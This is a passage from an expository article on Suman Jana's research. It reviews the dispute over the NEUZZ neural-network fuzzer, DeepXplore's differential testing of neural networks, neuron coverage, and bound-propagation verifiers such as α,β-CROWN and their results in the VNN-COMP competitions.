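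These figures are far below the 75% recall that the MTFuzz paper gives for a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Nicolae and colleagues averaged over edges, giving rare edges as much weight as common ones, which may explain part of the gap. They assumed NEUZZ's network would do equally badly because it has the same structure, but did not measure it separately.

The crash results show the same pattern. AFL++ found crashes in all 12 programs where any fuzzer did, AFL in six and NEUZZ in four. The total bug counts are less reliable, because the method used to sort crashes into separate bugs gives AFL++ a count of 4,174 in one text-matching library.

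Nicolae and colleagues attribute the earlier results partly to speed. Fuzzers can use a "persistent mode", which feeds a program many inputs without restarting it, but the earlier neural fuzzing papers seem to have restarted the program for each file. When they turned persistent mode off for four programs, AFL++ lost 56% to 84% of its coverage, while NEUZZ lost 3% to 44%. Slow tests therefore hide the main advantage of a fast fuzzer. But even with persistent mode off, Nicolae and colleagues could not reproduce NEUZZ's original lead over AFL.

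### The rebuttal

Jana's group replied the following year. She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, call the main conclusion "entirely wrong" and complain that Nicolae and colleagues never contacted them. They allege four errors in the way MLFuzz ran NEUZZ:

- An initialisation bug left NEUZZ without the benefit of persistent mode.
- NEUZZ crashed during the tests.
- The training data were unsuitable, with too little cleaning and preparation.
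- MLFuzz failed to collect some of the results NEUZZ produced.

After correcting these, they ran NEUZZ and AFL five times each on four of the programs. The table compares their results with percentages calculated from the 2023 paper.

| Program | NEUZZ, mean edges (2024) | AFL, mean edges (2024) | NEUZZ compared with AFL (2024) | NEUZZ compared with AFL (2023) | AFL++ compared with AFL (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
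| bloaty | 5,626 | 5,092 | +10% | −12% | +10% |
| curl | 9,086 | 8,878 | +2% | −31% | +3% |
| freetype | 8,267 | 6,157 | +34% | −20% | +3% |
| libxml | 8,433 | 6,619 | +27% | +1% | +88% |

The rebuttal is credible on the narrow question of whether NEUZZ can beat AFL. On nine programs in the 2023 tests, NEUZZ added almost nothing after AFL's first hour, which suggests a broken installation as much as a weak method. Wu and colleagues, who had no stake in NEUZZ, also found it ahead of AFL on average, though they restarted the program for every input. The 2023 finding that AFL beats NEUZZ on 20 of 23 programs is therefore in doubt, but four programs are too few to overturn it, and five runs are few for such a random process. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, notes that statistical tests make little sense with so few repetitions.

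The rebuttal does not address the finding about AFL++, because its corrected table compares NEUZZ only with AFL, which was a weak baseline by 2024. *FrameShift* (2025), which tested seven fuzzers or configurations on 16 programs, found that AFL was generally not competitive with AFL++ and another modern fuzzer, LibAFL. If AFL++ kept its 2023 lead over AFL, it would reach about as many edges as the corrected NEUZZ on bloaty and curl, fewer on freetype and far more on libxml. This estimate is rough because the two studies' edge counts are very different (AFL reached 14,220 edges on bloaty in 2023).

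The finding that Neuzz++ did poorly against AFL++ also stands, because the corrected table does not include Neuzz++. The two objections to the idea still hold as descriptions of the design, since fixing bugs in a test platform does not give the network labels for unseen edges. The claim that NEUZZ's own network learns almost nothing is less certain. She and colleagues say that NEUZZ needs training data generated from a single seed, but Nicolae and colleagues started with 94 seeds for bloaty and 41 for curl. If so, this is a practical drawback, because testers often have many sample files.

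### Where the method stands now

Nicolae and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction. The entry for *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) at CISPA, the German research centre where Zeller works, was modified in August 2026 and still contains the original conclusions. No outside group seems to have repeated the disputed comparison.

The closest thing to an independent test is a follow-up to MTFuzz from the University of the West of England, *Leveraging activation and optimisation layers as dynamic strategies* (2025). Bamohabbat Chafjiri, Legg and colleagues adjusted MTFuzz's network and training, and reached up to 23.8% more edges than MTFuzz on six programs. They compared their version only with MTFuzz, on the grounds that it had already proved superior to other fuzzers, so the result is not evidence of how either version compares with AFL++.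 They also found that one step in MTFuzz's published code never runs, because it requires a remainder of 3 after division by 2. Correcting this mistake made little difference to coverage on readelf.

Surveys still describe the method favourably. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) credits NEUZZ with substantial improvements over AFL on twelve real programs, although the original comparison used ten.

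There is little sign that practitioners use the method. Nicolae and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not, and more recent work treats AFL++ as the standard tool. For example, *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) uses AFL++ to look for crashes in software written by AI agents. NEUZZ's first author, Dongdong She, has also turned to other methods. In the FOX paper, She and colleagues contrast NEUZZ's neural network with their own "simpler model using fewer samples". *RandSet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from She's group in Hong Kong, improves AFL++ by having it choose from a small, random selection of seeds that together cover everything found so far. This raised coverage by 16.58% on one set of programs, without a neural network.

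Researchers still apply machine learning to fuzzing, but they now often use language models. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) examines language models that choose how to alter an input. Its main baseline is AFL++, which beat AFL and libFuzzer on 17 programs in four-hour runs and was chosen for that reason. In *ELFuzz* (2025), a language model writes programs that generate test files, and AFL++ uses those files as seeds. A language model can use what it learned about a file format in earlier training, whereas NEUZZ has to learn which bytes matter from a couple of thousand examples.

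After 24 hours, the files from ELFuzz still gave AFL++ a large advantage on SQLite (a database), cvc5 (a logic solver) and librsvg (an image library). On libxml2 and CPython, ordinary mutation had largely caught up. The comparison included other input generators but no neural smoothing fuzzers, and no published test seems to compare NEUZZ with a language-model fuzzer on the same programs.

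## Jana's work on testing and verifying neural networks

Jana's group used gradients to find faults in neural networks before doing the same for ordinary programs. Neural networks already have usable gradients, so the group did not need a surrogate. The work started with testing in 2017 and then moved on to verification.

### How DeepXplore finds faults

A neural network rarely crashes when it gives a wrong answer, so testers need another way to detect errors. They usually compare the network's answers with labels supplied by people, which is slow and only covers labelled data. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) avoids the labels by giving the same input to several networks trained for the same task. If two of them classify a picture as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong.

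DeepXplore searches for inputs that cause such disagreements. It starts with an input that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the input x to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x).

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. Increasing the first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, while increasing the second pushes network j away from it. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms. Every term has a gradient, so DeepXplore can use gradient ascent, moving the input in small steps in the direction that raises the total until the networks disagree.

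Users can limit how DeepXplore changes inputs to keep them realistic. In most of the image experiments, it could only make the whole picture lighter or darker. With Android apps, it could add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions, but could not change the code.

The last term is there to raise neuron coverage, which for a set of tests T and a network with neurons N is

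NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the neuron's output and t is a threshold. If five of a network's eight neurons exceed the threshold, coverage is 0.625. Pei and colleagues introduced this measure because code coverage is almost useless for neural networks. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code for each of their 15 networks, but activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any of them.

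| Task | Networks | Neurons in each | Disagreements found from 2,000 starting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 52 to 268 | 827 to 1,968 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 14,888 to 94,059 | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car from road images | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 844 to 1,560 | 1,720 to 1,930 |
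| Detecting malicious PDF files | Three built for the study | 402 to 802 | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | Three based on an earlier design | 102 to 402 | 2,000 for each |

In one driving example, a network correctly steered left, but steered right into a guardrail when DeepXplore slightly darkened the image. On average, DeepXplore found such an input in less than a second on a laptop.

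DeepXplore counts these disagreements as erroneous behaviours, but a disagreement does not prove which network is wrong. It also misses any mistake that all the networks share, and it struggles with nearly identical networks. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two copies of LeNet-1 whose training data differed by a single image.

Jana and his co-authors also tried to improve the digit networks by adding 100 of the generated inputs to the 60,000 training images. They labelled the new images by majority vote and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy rose by 1–3% more than it did with the same number of random images or of adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to fool a network. But the paper lists these networks' original accuracy as 98.3% to 99.0%, which is too high for a 3% gain, so the comparison must have used less accurate versions of the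 networks or a harder test set.

In another experiment, the researchers relabelled 30% of the 9s in the training data as 1s and used DeepXplore to identify 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The method required a second network trained on clean data, which someone with a corrupted dataset may not have.

### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

Raising neuron coverage is only useful if it leads to faults that testers would otherwise miss, and the DeepXplore paper has little evidence that it does. The most direct test compared runs on the digit networks with and without the coverage term. In three trials, the term raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, from between 67% and 69%, and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%.

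Pei and colleagues argue that the disagreements were more diverse, which matters more than their number because many may have the same cause. They measured diversity as the average distance between the new images and the original one, which was 7% to 30% greater. This shows that the images changed more, but it doesn't show that they exposed a wider range of faults.

In the networks that detect malicious PDFs, the ordinary test files already activated 100% of the neurons, yet DeepXplore still found 789 to 1,253 disagreements for each network. A tester who stopped at full neuron coverage would have missed all of them.

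An example in the paper suggests why. In the example, a network has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it mistakes a clown for a car when both are active. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would together cover both neurons, but neither picture would activate both at once and trigger the mistake. Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so it cannot show that this combination is untested.

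Other researchers have proposed finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares six, including the original. One of them, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, adapted from a standard for safety-critical software, is based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). This comes closer to addressing the clown problem, but only for pairs.

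Finer measures of coverage do not help if coverage is the wrong thing to measure. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak link between the two. Robustness is not the same as the number of faults a test set finds, so coverage might still help testers choose varied inputs, but a high coverage score is poor evidence that a network is safe. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses the analogy with ordinary software to explain why testers should look at neuron activity.

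DeepXplore's disagreements do not depend on this argument. Comparing networks finds mistakes whether or not neuron coverage means anything.

### Carrying bounds through a network

Jana's group built two verifiers in 2018, ReluVal and Neurify, and later worked with other universities on Beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. All four calculate limits on a network's output from limits on its input.

A very small network shows the difficulty. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

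A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, −x).

Many neural networks use the function max(0, z), known as ReLU. A ReLU neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two such neurons, A and B, to get y = A + B, and its answer stays the same as long as y is below 1.5. If y equals the absolute value of an input x between -1 and 1, then y never exceeds 1, so the network is robust for those inputs.

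The simplest method tracks a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Both A and B lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 and 2, a range too loose to prove anything. It ignores that A and B depend on the same x, and that one can therefore reach 1 only when the other is 0.

Symbolic bounds keep that connection by writing the limits as formulas in x. A graph of A is flat up to zero and then rises, so it never goes above the straight line between its two end points. The same is true of B:

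A ≤ (x + 1)/2 and B ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves that the answer cannot change. Neurify uses lines of this kind.

ReluVal is simpler. It keeps a formula only while a neuron is definitely on or off over the whole range, and otherwise uses plain numbers. In this example, that again gives y a limit of 2, so ReluVal would split the range in half. For x between 0 and 1, A equals x and B is 0, so y is at most 1, and the other half works the same way. Splitting is practical for a network with five inputs, but a small colour photograph has thousands, and there are far too many ways to divide their ranges.

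Later tools therefore split neurons instead of inputs. They consider separately the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off, calculate new bounds for each, and split again where the bounds are still too loose. This is the branch-and-bound method from the CAREER abstract, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes the problem as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every instance.

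Splitting a neuron also provides information, and Beta-CROWN's contribution is a cheap way to use it. Suppose that the output is y = A − B instead, and take the case in which A is off, so x cannot be positive. A is then 0 and B is at least −x, which gives y ≤ x. Over the original range from −1 to 1, that only shows that y is at most 1. But −x is never negative in this case, so adding any positive multiple β of it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

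y ≤ x + β(−x) = (1 − β)x.

With β = 1, the limit falls from 1 to 0. In this example one could instead cut the range at zero, but in a real network, whether a neuron is on may depend on thousands of inputs at once, so there is no single range to cut. Beta-CROWN uses gradients to find good values of β for many split neurons together, and graphics cards can do this for many cases in parallel.

According to the paper's abstract, reproduced on the research site Wizwand, Beta-CROWN verified a larger share of inputs than verifiers based on semidefinite programming, in about a thousandth of the time. Semidefinite programming is slow but usually gives very tight bounds.

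GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which here are constraints that can link several neurons. In the example, A and B can never both be on. A method that handles each neuron separately misses this constraint, and adding it can rule out combinations that no real input produces.

### Results in the verification competition

α,β-CROWN combines these techniques in one tool. (The α refers to adjusting the sloping lines, again with gradients.) Jana writes that the tool, built with collaborators, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Other records confirm this. The 2021 certificate awarded to Zhang, Xu and colleagues for *Alpha-Beta-CROWN* is for the highest overall score. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports a fourth consecutive win, and the tool is in first place in the results that Kaulen,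 Ladner and colleagues (2025) published in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

α,β-CROWN narrowly won again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, scored 2,278.6. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It gave one incorrect result.

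The competition is a better test than the experiments in the papers, because the organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. It is not completely neutral, because the competitors propose many of the problems and vote on which to include. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 problem sets in the main track in 2026, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. But the choice of problems is unlikely to account for a lead built up over six years and many different networks.

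Jana's share of this success is harder to judge. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists nine members on the 2021 team, two of whom, Jana and Shiqi Wang, were at Columbia. In 2025 and 2026 every member was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Huan Zhang leads the project. Jana therefore contributed to the recent wins through his earlier research, which the team still describes as central to the tool. Competitors have also used that research. OVAL, from the University of Oxford, relied on Beta-CROWN for some of its bounds in 2021, and Bright, from the University of Kent, uses the same technique in the 2026 competition.

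There is also some sign that the verifier is used outside research. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run it from MATLAB on networks used to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

### How large the verified networks are

Those collision-avoidance networks each have five inputs and 300 neurons. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable values) to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier from the previous decade called VGG-16, was used in only 18 of the problems.

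Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify than simpler designs of the same size. The competition's image-classifying transformers had two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many. One set of the competition's problems involves sentences, but the tools verify only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns each sentence into the list of numbers that the classifier reads, and the proof does not cover that model.

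Proofs take a lot of computation even for small image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained to be easy to verify, with α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows three of these networks. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The table gives the limit on changes as a fraction of the full range of pixel brightness.

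| Images and network | Largest change per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, standard network | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A guarantee that covers larger changes is more useful, but the network trained for the larger limit on CIFAR-10 is much less accurate. Even that limit, 8/255, is only about 3% of the brightness range, much less than the difference between noon and dusk.

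### What a robustness proof leaves out

Each input needs its own robustness proof, and the person who writes the specification must decide in advance which changes matter. Some problems in the competition deal with camera movement instead of separate changes to each pixel, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. DeepXplore can test much larger changes in lighting, or block out part of the picture, but it proves nothing about the inputs it does not try.

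Robustness also does not guarantee accuracy. A network that labels every picture a stop sign is perfectly robust, because no change to the picture alters its answer. The certified column above therefore counts only images that the network classified correctly before any change. A proof about a car's image classifier does not cover the software that decides what to do with the label.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network can give a different answer from the one the proof predicts when an input is very close to the boundary between two answers. The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened their rules on counterexamples for this reason, and acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

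Verifiers can also have bugs. Agate, an early-stage tool, returned 955 incorrect or incomplete results in 2026, largely because of a last-minute mistake in its code. NeuralSAT, a more established tool, returned 94. The competition now includes problems with known answers to catch such errors. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Programs, networks and AI agents

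An older Columbia University profile of Jana describes his interest in testing and verifying machine-learning systems in rare conditions, such as unusual lighting for self-driving cars. He now aims more broadly for a "unified science of trustworthy computation" that would use the same mathematics for programs, neural networks and AI agents (systems in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal).

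DeepXplore and the verifiers treat a neural network as a program to test or prove correct. NEUZZ applies a related idea to ordinary programs, making them smooth enough to search like a network. According to Jana, the group has since extended NEUZZ's approach to analysing compiled software and to finding invariants, which are conditions that always hold at a particular point in a program.

The case for agents is much less developed. None of the tools Jana names as examples is for agents, and many agents depend on language models far larger than anything in the verification competition. Jana proposes to get around the problem of size by finding compact descriptions of what a system can do, "small enough to reason about and precise enough to verify". It is difficult to achieve both at once. A surrogate network like NEUZZ's is a compact description of a program, but the one that Nicolae and colleagues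 tested was far from precise.
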